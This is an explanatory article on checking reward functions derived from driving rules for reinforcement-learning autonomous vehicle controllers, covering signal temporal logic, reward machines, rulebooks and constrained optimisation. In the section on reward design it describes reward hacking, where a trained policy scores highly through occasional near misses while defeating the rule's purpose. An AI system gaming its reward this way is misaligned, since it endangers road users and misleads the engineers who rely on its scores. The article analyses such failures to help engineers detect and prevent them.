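# Verifying and validating reward functions derived from specifications for autonomous vehicles

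## From a written rule to a trained driving controller

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Engineers can write that software by hand or train parts of it. One training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher total rewards. Someone has to decide how to compute the reward.

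Many written rules govern driving, from traffic law to a manufacturer's own safety requirements. Here, a specification is any written statement of what the vehicle must or must not do, in natural language or in logic. A specification-derived reward is computed from such rules, rather than learned from examples of people driving, so that the car receives more reward when it obeys them. A car trained on such a reward may still break the rules, for several unrelated reasons.

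### The terms, in one driving task

Following another car is one of the simplest driving tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the program receives the car's own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the distance between the two, and outputs an acceleration. The three inputs make up the state, and the acceleration is the action. The policy, or controller, is the function that turns what the vehicle observes into its next action. In recent systems it is normally a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers.

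Now suppose the reward is +1 at every moment when the gap to the car ahead is at least 10 metres and −5 at every moment when it is less. A very short drive with gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres earns 1, −5 and 1. The sum of rewards over one drive is the return, here −3. Traffic varies, so the same policy earns different returns on different drives. If the policy earns 3 on nine drives out of ten, and −3 on the tenth because the car ahead brakes sharply, its expected return is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4. In symbols, for a policy π and rewards r over T steps,

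$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,]$$

and training tries to make J as large as possible. Many training algorithms, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, amount to a loop of two steps: estimate J for the current policy from experience, then use the estimate to pick a better policy.

Many set-ups also discount future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each time step. This can matter a lot for safety rules. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps a second, a violation five seconds away counts for about half a percent as much as one happening now.

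### Which part of the car the policy replaces

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical conventional self-driving system as a chain of components. Perception and localisation software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a map of nearby objects and the car's position. Planning software picks a route, then a manoeuvre, then a path. Control software sends the brake, throttle and steering commands that keep the car on that path.

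A trained policy can replace planning, control, or the whole chain. Some of the policies that Li and colleagues survey choose only a manoeuvre, such as "change lane left" or "yield", which ordinary software then carries out. Others output a target point or a path, and still others set steering and acceleration directly. End-to-end policies turn sensor data into driving commands. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists a 2020 example by Osiński and colleagues that steered using images from a single camera, both in a simulator and in the real world.

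The type of policy affects what can be checked. When a policy outputs "keep lane", downstream software sets the gap to the car ahead. An end-to-end policy may never compute that gap as a number, so the checker has to get it from somewhere else.

Components that each work correctly can also produce faulty behaviour when combined. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a design with three functions that were each straightforward in isolation. The path planner drew a sharp turn, the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a safety system braked whenever the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle. Braking slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit and made the car stray further. The car could end up stuck at the corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

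### Writing the rule as a formula

To compute a reward from a rule, engineers first need a version of the rule with an exact meaning. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time, is one way to get it, and Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, found it to be the preferred logic for road rules in the work they reviewed. The rule "the gap to the car ahead is always at least 10 metres" becomes

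$$G_{[0,T]}\,(d(t) \ge 10)$$

where d(t) is the gap at time t, and G, for "globally", means at every moment from the start of the drive to its end at time T.

A drive either satisfies this formula or violates it, but STL also supplies a number for how comfortably or how badly. That number is the robustness. For a plain comparison it is the margin, d(t) − 10. For "always" it is the smallest margin over the whole drive:

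$$\rho = \min_{t}\,(d(t) - 10)$$

Gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres have margins of 2, −1 and 1, so the drive's robustness is −1, the smallest margin. This means the drive violated the rule and the car was one metre too close at the worst moment. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead, so the rule "at some moment the gap is at least 10 metres" has robustness +2 on the same drive.

Positive robustness values also show how narrowly a signal passes. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America show two signals that satisfy the same formula, one with robustness 5 and the other with 0.5. A small disturbance could make the second signal fail. Robustness does not measure how long a violation lasts. Gaps of 9, 9 and 9 metres also score −1, although the car was too close the whole time.

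The term "safety specification" causes confusion because in formal logic it means any rule of the form "this never happens", whether or not the thing is dangerous. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example "stay in lane for all times", which is a safety specification even though changing lanes is often acceptable. A single formula is not enough for rules that unfold in stages or compete with one another. Reward machines track progress through a staged rule, and rulebooks rank competing rules by priority.

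### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that an artefact meets its stated specification. Validation is checking that the specification, and the behaviour it produces, are what people need in the real setting. Some engineers use the words interchangeably, but the distinction is worth keeping. Computing the robustness of a thousand recorded drives and finding none below zero is verification, but only of those drives. Asking whether 10 metres is a safe distance is validation, and checking more drives against the specification would not answer it.

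Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that a system can be correct only relative to the properties somebody wrote down, and that a mathematical guarantee applies to the model of the system, not to the system itself. They also show that written rules can conflict even without any software. One Singapore driving handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. When a car is badly parked beside such a line on a narrow road, no controller can pass it and satisfy both rules.

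### Four claims, and how each can fail

Anyone who says that a car trained on a specification-derived reward drives properly is making four claims at once:

1. The specification is right.
2. The reward agrees with the specification.
3. The trained controller satisfies the specification.
4. The result holds on the road.

The 10-metre rule can go wrong at each of these points while the other three are in order.

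**The specification is right.** The rule's 10-metre gap is far too short at speed, so a car could satisfy the rule on every drive and still be tailgating. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems, sets a minimum following distance for cars of 6.7 metres at 20 km/h, 10.8 metres at 30 km/h and 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. By interpolation, the minimum reaches 10 metres at about 28 km/h. For faster roads, Britain's Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*. At the British motorway limit of 112 km/h, two seconds is about 62 metres, and a car covers 10 metres in about a third of a second.

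The same rule is too strict in a crawling queue, where the regulation allows a gap of 2 metres at 7 km/h. "Always" is also wrong, because when another driver cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the car behind. The regulation then requires that car to restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The Toyota slides make a similar point about an even simpler requirement, "never crash", which is not sufficient until someone specifies the exceptions.

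**The reward agrees with the specification.** Suppose the rule is correct but the programmer rewards the car for its average gap. The drive with gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres averages 10.7 metres. A drive at a steady 10.5 metres, which never breaks the rule, scores lower. A drive with gaps of 30, 30 and 4 metres scores higher than both. The fault may stay hidden for a long time, because a car that happens to stay well back will have a high average without breaking the rule. The reward is still bad, and a policy that learned to score highly through occasional near misses would be reward hacking, which means getting a high reward while defeating its purpose.

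**The trained controller satisfies the specification.** This can fail even when the rule is sensible and the reward matches it exactly, say 1 for a drive with no violation and 0 for any other. If training stops too early, or the car ahead seldom brakes hard in the simulator, the policy can brake late when the car ahead does brake hard. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* identifies insufficient exposure to diverse driving scenarios as a frequent problem for reinforcement learning.

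Repairing this can slow learning, because a reward that arrives only at the end of a drive does not show the training algorithm which of several thousand actions caused the failure. Knox and colleagues argue that this makes it tempting to add reward shaping, extra reward that speeds up learning but does not itself measure a desired outcome. One of their examples is a reward for increasing the distance from other vehicles. A programmer who starts with an exact reward, finds that the car learns too slowly and adds a bonus for distance is close to repeating the average-gap mistake.

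**The result must also hold on the road.** In the simulator, the policy received the true gap. On a wet road, the sensor reports 11 metres when the real distance is 8, so the robustness is +1 when computed from the car's own log but −2 when computed from the real positions. The policy responded to its input as it had learned to. Spray causes difficulty for human drivers too, as the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions* warns. The same page puts stopping distances in the wet at double the dry figure or more. That is a separate problem, because it means the rule itself should have required a longer gap.

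Claims about how a controller drives on the road therefore need a stated scope. Keeping its distance on a dry motorway does not show that it will do so on a wet one. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. Regulation 157, for example, covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic, at speeds up to 130 km/h. It also ties the maximum speed to what the sensors can handle in the current conditions.

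### What "trained to maximise the reward" establishes

When developers say a controller was trained to maximise some reward, they are describing the training procedure, not how the car behaves. Training takes the reward as given, so it cannot reveal that the rule was wrong or that the reward departs from the rule. As Knox and colleagues put it, a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. The trained controller may also fall far short of the maximum reward. If training took place in a simulator, it included wet roads only if somebody programmed them.

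Even a policy that maximises expected return can break the rule. If the earlier reward of +1 and −5 also included a bonus of 1 for arriving early, a cautious policy that never breaks the gap rule and never arrives early would earn 3 on every drive. A pushier policy that always arrives early, but breaks the rule for one moment in every tenth drive, would earn 4 on nine drives out of ten and −2 on the tenth, an expected return of 3.4. Training that works perfectly would pick the pushier policy. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 would put the cautious policy ahead, but the pushier one would win again if it cut its violations to one drive in a thousand. The rule must always hold, but expected return is an average, so enough small gains can outweigh a rare violation.

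The mean return over many test drives is an unbiased estimate of the expected return for the simulator and traffic mix used in those drives. If the reward is 1 for a compliant drive and 0 for any other, the mean estimates the share of compliant drives under those conditions.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

According to *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020), formal verification can prove that a known model has no failures, but it has to consider every possible execution and often does not scale to large problems. Black-box methods need only a system's inputs and outputs, so they apply to far more systems. One such method, falsification, automatically searches for scenarios in which the controller violates its specification, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

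Simulators and real cars involve a similar trade-off. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* describes virtual tests as cheap, fast, controllable and safe, but not fully accurate, because a simulator is only a model of reality. Physical tests avoid that inaccuracy but are slow, expensive and sometimes hazardous. None of the methods in the table below covers all four claims, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

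| Evidence | Claim it mainly bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human studies and legal analysis | The specification is right | Covers only the situations studied |
| Theory of translating rules into rewards | The reward agrees with the specification | Holds only under the theorem's assumptions |
| Reward audits | The reward agrees with the specification | Can find faults, cannot show there are none |
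| Training experiments | The trained controller satisfies the specification | Tied to one algorithm and one simulator |
| Formal proof | The trained controller satisfies the specification | Applies to a model, and scales poorly |
| Simulation tests and falsification | The trained controller satisfies the specification; in part, the result holds on the road | Only as accurate as the simulator |
| Road data | The result holds on the road; in part, the specification is right | Slow and costly to collect, with few rare events |

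## How specifications are turned into rewards

A designer can turn the rule that the gap to the car ahead must always be at least 10 metres into a reward in at least five ways, which give the same drive different scores. Each combines parts that a reviewer can trace to a clause of the specification with parts that the designer added. For example, the 10-metre threshold comes from the rule, but the designer chose the penalty of 5 for breaking it, so a reviewer can't determine from the rule whether 5 is enough.

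### Weighted sums of penalties and bonuses

Most designers write one term for each objective and add the terms up. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed use a plain sum, which gives safety no priority over comfort. Others put a weight in front of each term:

$$r = w_{safety}\,r_{safety} + w_{progress}\,r_{progress} + w_{comfort}\,r_{comfort} + w_{rules}\,r_{rules}$$

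For the gap rule, the last term could be −1 at every moment when the gap is below 10 metres and 0 otherwise. The reward in the earlier examples is a sum of this kind, with a bonus of +1 and a penalty of −5.

The individual terms vary a lot between papers. Many use a fixed penalty for any collision, and Abouelazm and colleagues object that this treats a minor bump at low speed like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed, so the penalty for a crash at 14 m/s is about 44 times that for one at 2 m/s. Other designers penalise near misses using the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. None of the papers in the review strictly enforces a speed limit. They penalise speeding by how far the car exceeds the limit, so speeding can still increase the total reward if the gain from other terms is larger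 than the penalty.

Averaging over rules has a side effect of its own. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a model that turns images and text into driving commands. Its reward averages the scores of the n rules that apply in the current scene, adds a small bonus for the fraction satisfied, and subtracts a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did:

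$$r_{rules} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + 0.05\,\frac{n_{pass}}{n}$$

Here s_i is the score on rule i and n_pass is the number of rules satisfied. If a satisfied rule scored 1 and a broken one 0, breaking the gap rule would lower the reward by 0.525 when two rules apply and by 0.105 when ten do. The penalty for breaking the gap rule therefore shrinks as the scene gets more complicated, although the rule itself is unchanged.

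A reviewer can trace the condition "gap below 10 metres" to its clause and check that the code tests it correctly. The weights and most of the progress and comfort terms don't come from any clause. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, grant that weights are easy to build into an optimisation problem, but note that good weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people misread them, and that terms in different units often need rescaling first.

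Knox and colleagues gave an example, which Abouelazm and colleagues repeat, of how a reward that adds up separate penalties can go badly wrong. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the road, and the car loses 1 unit of reward for each second it waits and 100 for a crash. Each penalty looks reasonable on its own, but crashing gives a higher total reward than waiting for more than 100 seconds.

### STL robustness as the reward

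An STL formula has a numerical robustness value, which the designer can use instead of inventing a penalty. When two rules are combined, the robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of their two values, and the robustness of "A or B" is the larger.

The most faithful version gives zero reward during the drive and a reward equal to the robustness at the end. For the drive with gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres, the return is −1, the same as the robustness of the rule. Like any reward given only at the end, it slows learning. It also depends only on the worst moment, so driving better at any other moment does not increase it.

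The obvious fix is to pay each step's margin as it happens. This is a mistake, and an easy one to make. The margins are 2, −1 and 1, and they add up to +2, although the car broke the rule. Two more drives show how far the ranking can go wrong:

| Gaps in metres | +1 or −5 per step | Sum of margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 11 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 | +3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
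| 9, 9, 9 | −15 | −3 | −1 |

The sum of margins ranks the drive that broke the rule above the steady drive that kept it. It puts drives of equal length in the same order as the average gap does, because it equals the number of steps times (average gap − 10).

The program can give a reward at each step without this loss if it stores the smallest margin so far. The first reward is the first step's margin, and each later reward is the change in that running minimum. In the example drive, the rewards are 2, −3 and 0. Without discounting, they add up to −1, the smallest margin of the drive. But the reward now depends on the running minimum as well as the current gap, so the state has to include both.

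One remembered number is enough for "always", but rules with several nested time conditions need more. The common remedy is to add the recent history of visited states to the current one, which Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, describe as intractable for rules that cover long periods. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use a range of possible values while the drive is still going on. After a first gap of 12 metres, the final robustness of the gap rule can be anything from −10 (the cars touch) to +2. After the gap of 9 metres it can be at most −1, so the rule is already broken. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that these running values give little information about rules that cover a whole drive, and prefer to use them for rules about the last few steps.

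Bozkurt and colleagues argue that robustness is useful when sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, because it measures how strongly a drive satisfies the rule. A reviewer can also trace almost all of the reward value back to the formula. The designer still chooses the units for each margin, when to give the reward, and what reward to add for progress.

Maximising expected robustness can also favour a policy that breaks the rule more often. Suppose one policy keeps every drive at a robustness of +2, while another reaches +20 on half its drives and −1 on the rest. The second has a higher expected robustness, 9.5, but breaks the rule on half its drives. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore train policies to maximise the probability of satisfying the rule rather than expected robustness. Uncapped robustness also rewards a car for dropping ever further back, since a gap of 200 metres scores +190.

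### Deriving the reward from a verified model

Both constructions so far measure only the current gap. A car 12 metres behind another has a margin of +2, but if it is closing at 6 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², it needs 6 metres to match the other car's speed and has only 2, so it will break the rule whatever it does.

Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a forward-looking reward from a formal proof. They start from a hybrid-systems model, which combines discrete decisions (brake or accelerate) with continuous motion. They adapted an existing model of a train protection system to a car obeying speed limits. A theorem prover shows that every behaviour the model allows is safe. The ModelPlex method then turns the model into a runtime monitor, an arithmetic formula that can be evaluated quickly while the car drives. The formula takes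 the measurements before and after the controller picks an acceleration, and is true if the model allows that choice.

The heart of this monitor is the distance S at which the car has to start braking for a lower limit ahead:

$$S = \frac{v^2 - d^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\right)$$

Here v is the current speed, d the upcoming speed limit, A and B the strongest acceleration and braking, and ε the time between decisions. The first term is the braking distance, and the second allows for what the car might do before its next decision. With the simulator's values (3 m/s² for both A and B, and 0.1 seconds for ε), a car doing 80 km/h must brake fully from about 66 metres before a 40 km/h sign. When the car is further than S from the sign, the monitor allows any acceleration within the car's limits if the car is at or below the current speed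 limit, and only coasting or braking if it is above it. Within S, the monitor allows only full braking.

To get a reward, Qian and Mitsch replace true and false with a number in the same way as STL does, taking the smallest margin for "and" and the largest for "or". Full braking needs special treatment. It is an equality (the acceleration is exactly −3), and an equality has no margin to spare, so a plain minimum would be 0 for every correct choice and would hide changes in everything else. They therefore leave out an equality once it holds and use the remaining margins. The reward then combines this number, R_S, with a goal reward R_G for driving well:

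$$R = \begin{cases} R_G & \text{if the monitor is true} \\ R_G + R_S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R_S has no effect while the monitor is true because rewarding extra margin could make the car overcautious, which is also the problem with the 200-metre gap.

Qian and Mitsch say their approach provides a rigorously checked safety specification and a reward that inherits the model's predictive ability and guarantees. The reward does preserve the monitor's verdict in its sign. But the guarantees don't extend to the trained car, because the goal reward R_G can still outweigh the safety reward R_S, and Qian and Mitsch report that some of their trained agents broke speed limits.

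The designer also determines much of the reward. The monitor's margins are in metres, metres per second and metres per second squared, and a plain minimum compares them without regard to units. If the car has 30 metres, 2 m/s and 1 m/s² to spare, the acceleration margin determines the result only because 1 is the smallest number. Qian and Mitsch correct for this with scaling functions, which stretch or shrink a margin but keep its sign. One of them cubes violations to increase the penalty. This turns a violation of 2 into 8, but it reduces a violation of 0.5 to 0.125. Their version for speed uses a cube root for violations smaller than 1, which increases the penalty for those too.

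They also add an offset of −1, so that a violation always lowers the reward more than the goal terms can, and they keep hand-weighted penalties for slow driving, energy use and jerk. Finally, someone has to connect the model's symbols to the simulator's variables. In one set-up, Qian and Mitsch deliberately changed this connection so that the monitor favoured reaching each speed limit by the end of its zone rather than before the start. The proof was still valid, but the reward encouraged a different way of driving, which a reviewer who checked only the proof would miss.

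### Rules that refer to the past

Some rules cannot be expressed as a reward on the current state because they depend on what the car did earlier. One example is the rule that a car must stop before entering a junction. If two cars reach the same position two metres past the line at 10 km/h, but only one of them stopped first, a reward computed only from position and speed must be the same for both.

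STL can express the rule with an operator for the past. Halder and colleagues include "once", written O, in their version of the language, and with it the rule becomes

$$G\,(\text{enters} \Rightarrow O_{[0,5]}\,(v = 0))$$

In words, whenever the car enters the junction, it was stationary at some moment in the last five seconds. Without the time window, a stop at a traffic light two kilometres back would count. The designer usually has to choose the length of the window, because a rule written for drivers doesn't need to state it. For the same reason, the designer usually has to decide that a measured speed of 0.1 m/s is close enough to zero.

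Writing a rule as a formula makes it precise but does not give the policy a memory. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), but a reward for obeying a stop line also depends on whether the car has already stopped. The usual fix is to add a variable such as "has stopped at this line" to the state. The policy also needs this variable as an input, because without it the policy cannot distinguish a car that still has to stop from one that may go.

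### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that organises this kind of memory. It runs alongside the car, changes state when certain events happen, and outputs a reward on each change. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give the standard four-part definition: a set of machine states U, a starting state u₀, a function δ_u that picks the next machine state from the current one and the events just observed, and a function δ_r that sets the reward for each transition. A separate labelling function determines which events have happened.

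For the stop rule, the machine starts in the state "not stopped" and moves to "stopped" if the car comes to rest at the line. Entering the junction from "stopped" carries no penalty, while entering from "not stopped" moves the machine to "violated" and gives a penalty of 1. The policy receives the machine's state along with the car's position and speed, so it can distinguish a car that stopped at the line from one that didn't, even after both have crossed it.

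The gap rule needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". If the machine gives a reward of −1 when it moves from "kept" to "broken" and never moves back, then gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres produce a total reward of −1, and so do gaps of 9, 9 and 9. This follows the literal meaning of "always", but it means that once the car has broken the rule, it receives no further penalty for tailgating for the rest of the drive. A designer who wants the car to drop back again has to add a return transition and choose a reward for it.

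A reward machine's transitions are easy to audit because a reviewer can match each arrow in the diagram to a clause of the rule. A finite machine is also small enough to model-check before training. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues similarly claim that the explicit stages in their version make it possible to trace why the machine assigned a reward. Abouelazm and colleagues, who propose reward machines for switching between driving contexts, warn that splitting the driving task into specific contexts can lead to over-engineering.

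A specification may not determine the rewards on the machine's arrows, so designers have to choose them. In one of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' tests, a cart balancing a pole has to visit region A and then region B. The designers set the reward at 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some policies reached A and stayed there, receiving a total of about 800, compared with about 3,000 for a successful run. The designers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the wrong side for 300 steps, a limit that was not in the task description. With this addition, all ten training runs succeeded.

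### Reward machines with clocks and STL conditions

An ordinary reward machine tracks the order of events but has no clock. It can count steps by using a separate state for each one, but this gets unwieldy. Driving rules often depend on duration. For example, Regulation 157 limits how long a car can take to drop back after another car cuts in.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. A transition in a timed reward machine can have a condition such as "clock x is above 3" and can reset clocks to zero. For the gap rule with a cut-in exception, the machine resets a clock when the gap falls below 10 metres. It returns to "kept" if the gap recovers within, say, three seconds, and moves to "broken" if it doesn't. With this machine, the example drive, sampled once a second, breaks no rule because the gap was back at 11 metres within the three seconds. The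 reviewer can trace the exception to the regulation, but not the three-second limit.

Roy and colleagues' machines can also penalize time spent waiting in a state. In one example, two drives take the same actions but wait in different places, and the drive that waits where the penalty is lower has a return of 6.4, compared with 5.1 for the other. The researchers see this fine control over rewards as the advantage over methods that only give a reward of 1 for satisfying a timed rule and 0 for breaking it. However, the designer has to choose more numbers, and the policy has to learn how long to wait as well as what to do.

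Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep the machine simple and put STL formulas on its transitions, because translating a whole temporal-logic specification into a machine typically produces a large one that is hard to compare with the original rule. In a simulated highway task, one such formula is true when another car has been in front and too close for ten steps in a row, so the machine responds to tailgating but not when the gap is only briefly too small. They still tuned the rewards by hand to balance avoiding collisions, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Lowering one of those rewards made the car satisfy the lane preference more often.

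Bozkurt and colleagues instead build the entire machine from the STL formula. It gives a small reward r for each step spent in an accepting state, meaning one compatible with satisfying the rule, and the discounting keeps the return from exceeding 1. Under the theorem's conditions, a policy whose return reaches 1 satisfies the rule with certainty. When a rule starts a new timed obligation, such as "get back within one second", the machine starts another copy of itself with its own clock. When a rule can be satisfied in more than one way, the policy has to choose which way to aim for, in addition to choosing its driving actions.

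This leaves the designer with fewer numbers to choose, but some remain. Bozkurt and colleagues treat each measurement as if it were noisy, so a margin becomes a probability that the condition holds. In their worked example, a margin of 0 counts as 50%, a margin of 0.1 as 60%, and a margin of 0.5 or more as certain. With these values, a car holding a steady gap of 10.1 metres would never break a 10-metre gap rule, yet the machine would give it a 60% chance of compliance at each step and only about 8% after five steps, so its reward would shrink to almost nothing. This may be a sensible way to discourage small margins, but the reduction comes from the noise setting rather than the rule. The designer also limits how many copies the machine can keep, and any beyond the limit count as failures.

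### Rulebooks

The constructions described so far mostly use weights to handle conflicting rules. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed an alternative called the rulebook. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a finite set of rules with an order of priority. One rule can outrank another, two rules can be equally important, or the rulebook can leave their relative priority unspecified. Every rule has a violation score. For example, if the furthest a car strays into the next lane is one metre, its score for violating "stay in lane" could be 1 metre.

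If every rule has its own rank, two drives can be compared lexicographically, much as words are put in alphabetical order. The drive with the lower violation of the top rule wins, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie. Suppose the gap rule ranks above punctuality. Drive A lets the gap fall one metre short and arrives on time, while drive B keeps the gap and arrives 20 seconds late. Drive B wins, and would still win if it were an hour late.

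Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a broken-down car blocking the lane. Any plan that collides ranks below every plan that doesn't. Among the collision-free plans, the one that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return. This ranking doesn't require anyone to decide how many metres of progress a lane violation is worth.

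However, reinforcement learning normally needs a single number, and a strict order is hard to express as one. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) approximates the order with a weighted sum in which the lower-priority weights shrink as a parameter k grows. With weights of 1 for the gap and 1/k for lateness, plan A gets a penalty of 1 and plan B a penalty of 20/k, so the sum ranks them correctly once k is above 20. If plan A had fallen short by only a millimetre, k would have to be above 20,000. For any two plans some k is large enough, but in general no single k works for every pair, and very unequal weights make the calculation numerically unstable. The method therefore raises k gradually while searching for a plan.

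Halder and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding. They sort each rule's violation into a limited number of levels and pack the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With three rules and 16 levels per rule, the total would be 256a + 16b + c, where a, b and c are the rules' levels in order of importance, and one extra level of a would outweigh any combination of b and c. The priorities are then exact between levels, but differences within a level are lost, and the designer chooses how wide the levels are.

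Both of these methods choose a manoeuvre by comparing possible manoeuvres, without training a policy on a reward. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) does put a rulebook into a reward, by scaling the term for each priority level with a coefficient between 0 and 1. Higher levels get larger coefficients, but these are fixed weights, so enough small gains at lower levels can still outweigh a violation at the top. Abouelazm and colleagues describe another system, by Li and Czarnecki, that learns its goals in strict order. It needs no weights, but someone has to tune a threshold for each goal.

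For a reviewer, the rulebook's advantage is its explicit priorities. Xiao and colleagues use these priorities in a pass/fail test that rejects a drive if their method can find another that violates the rules less. However, the order of priorities often isn't set by any clause in the traffic code, because traffic codes mostly list duties without ranking them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a basic order is often similar across countries, and that studies or local data could fill in the rest. The designer also decides how to score a violation over time. If the required gap is 10 metres, a drive with gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres is as bad as one with gaps of 9, 9 and 9 when scored by the worst moment, but the second is three times worse when scored by total shortfall.

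A strict priority order can also be too rigid. If the gap rule ranks above arrival time, a car would have to arrive an hour late rather than let the gap fall one millimetre short, which hardly anyone writing a gap rule would intend.

### A separate cost with a limit

A designer can also keep the rule out of the reward altogether. The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running total, the cost, and a limit δ on it:

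$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[\,r_1 + \dots + r_T\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[\,c_1 + \dots + c_T\,] \le \delta$$

For the gap rule, the cost c is 1 at every moment when the gap is below 10 metres and 0 otherwise, so the example drive has a total cost of 1. The reward can then cover only the other goals, such as a bonus of 1 for arriving early. The cautious policy from the earlier example has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The pushier policy, which violates the rule once in every ten drives, has a reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.1. A limit of 0.05 on the expected cost rules out the pushier policy, even if the bonus is raised to 1,000. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, a large enough bonus would outweigh the penalty for violations.

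However, the limit applies to the average cost. A policy that drives cautiously half the time and pushily the other half has an expected cost of 0.05, so it is allowed. A limit of 0.1 would also allow a policy that tailgates for 100 moments on one drive in a thousand.

Training usually reintroduces a weight as a multiplier λ. The algorithm trains on r − λc, raising λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In the example, the pushier policy stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 10, a number the designer did not have to guess. Only a limit of zero matches "always", but with that limit λ can never fall, and it rises with every violation in training. To avoid this, designers must set a limit above zero, which departs from the specification. Unlike a penalty of 5, a limit of 0.1 at least lets a reviewer see the size of the departure, which is one moment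 too close in every ten drives.

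## What theory proves about the translation

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so the quality of a specification-derived reward depends on how closely that policy matches the one most likely to satisfy the specification. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) makes this exact by requiring that every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. This must hold for any transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state given the current state and action. The requirement is strict but sensible for driving, because the person writing the reward doesn't know how often other drivers will brake or cut in.

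Several of the rewards described earlier fail this condition, and for some specifications no reward of a given type can meet it. Most of the theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, which a real car doesn't have.

### High average robustness with frequent violations

Expected robustness, as noted earlier, can favour a policy that breaks the rule more often. Suppose policy A has a robustness of +5 in 90% of drives and −1 in the other 10%, while policy B always has +1. Their expected robustness is

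$$E_A = 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 4.4, \qquad E_B = 1$$

Capping the reward at +1 looks like an easy fix, and it does put B ahead of A. But it fails for a policy C that keeps the rule on every drive by only half a metre:

| Policy | Drives that keep the rule | Expected robustness | Expected robustness, capped at +1 | Expected reward of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
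| B | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a reward to always rank policies by their probability of satisfying the rule, it must give every compliant drive the same value and every other drive a single lower value. If those values are 1 and 0, the expected return equals that probability. Such a reward does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable margin, which makes learning harder.

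A cap on robustness still makes it possible to bound the share of drives that break the rule. If robustness can't exceed c and its expected value is E, at most a fraction 1 − E/c of drives break the rule, because violating drives have negative robustness and the rest have at most c. With a cap of 1, an expected robustness of 0.99 means that at most 1% of drives break the rule.

### How large a penalty has to be

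A similar trade-off affects weighted sums. Suppose a car can earn up to 600 per drive for progress, and loses W on any drive in which it breaks the rule. A safer policy that lowers the probability of a violation by d saves W × d on average, but it may give up as much as 600 in progress. The safer policy is therefore certain to have the higher return only if

$$W > \frac{600}{d}$$

The penalty must exceed 60,000 for d = 0.01 and 600 million for d = 0.000001. These are worst-case thresholds. If a safer policy gives up only 6 in progress, they are a hundredth as large.

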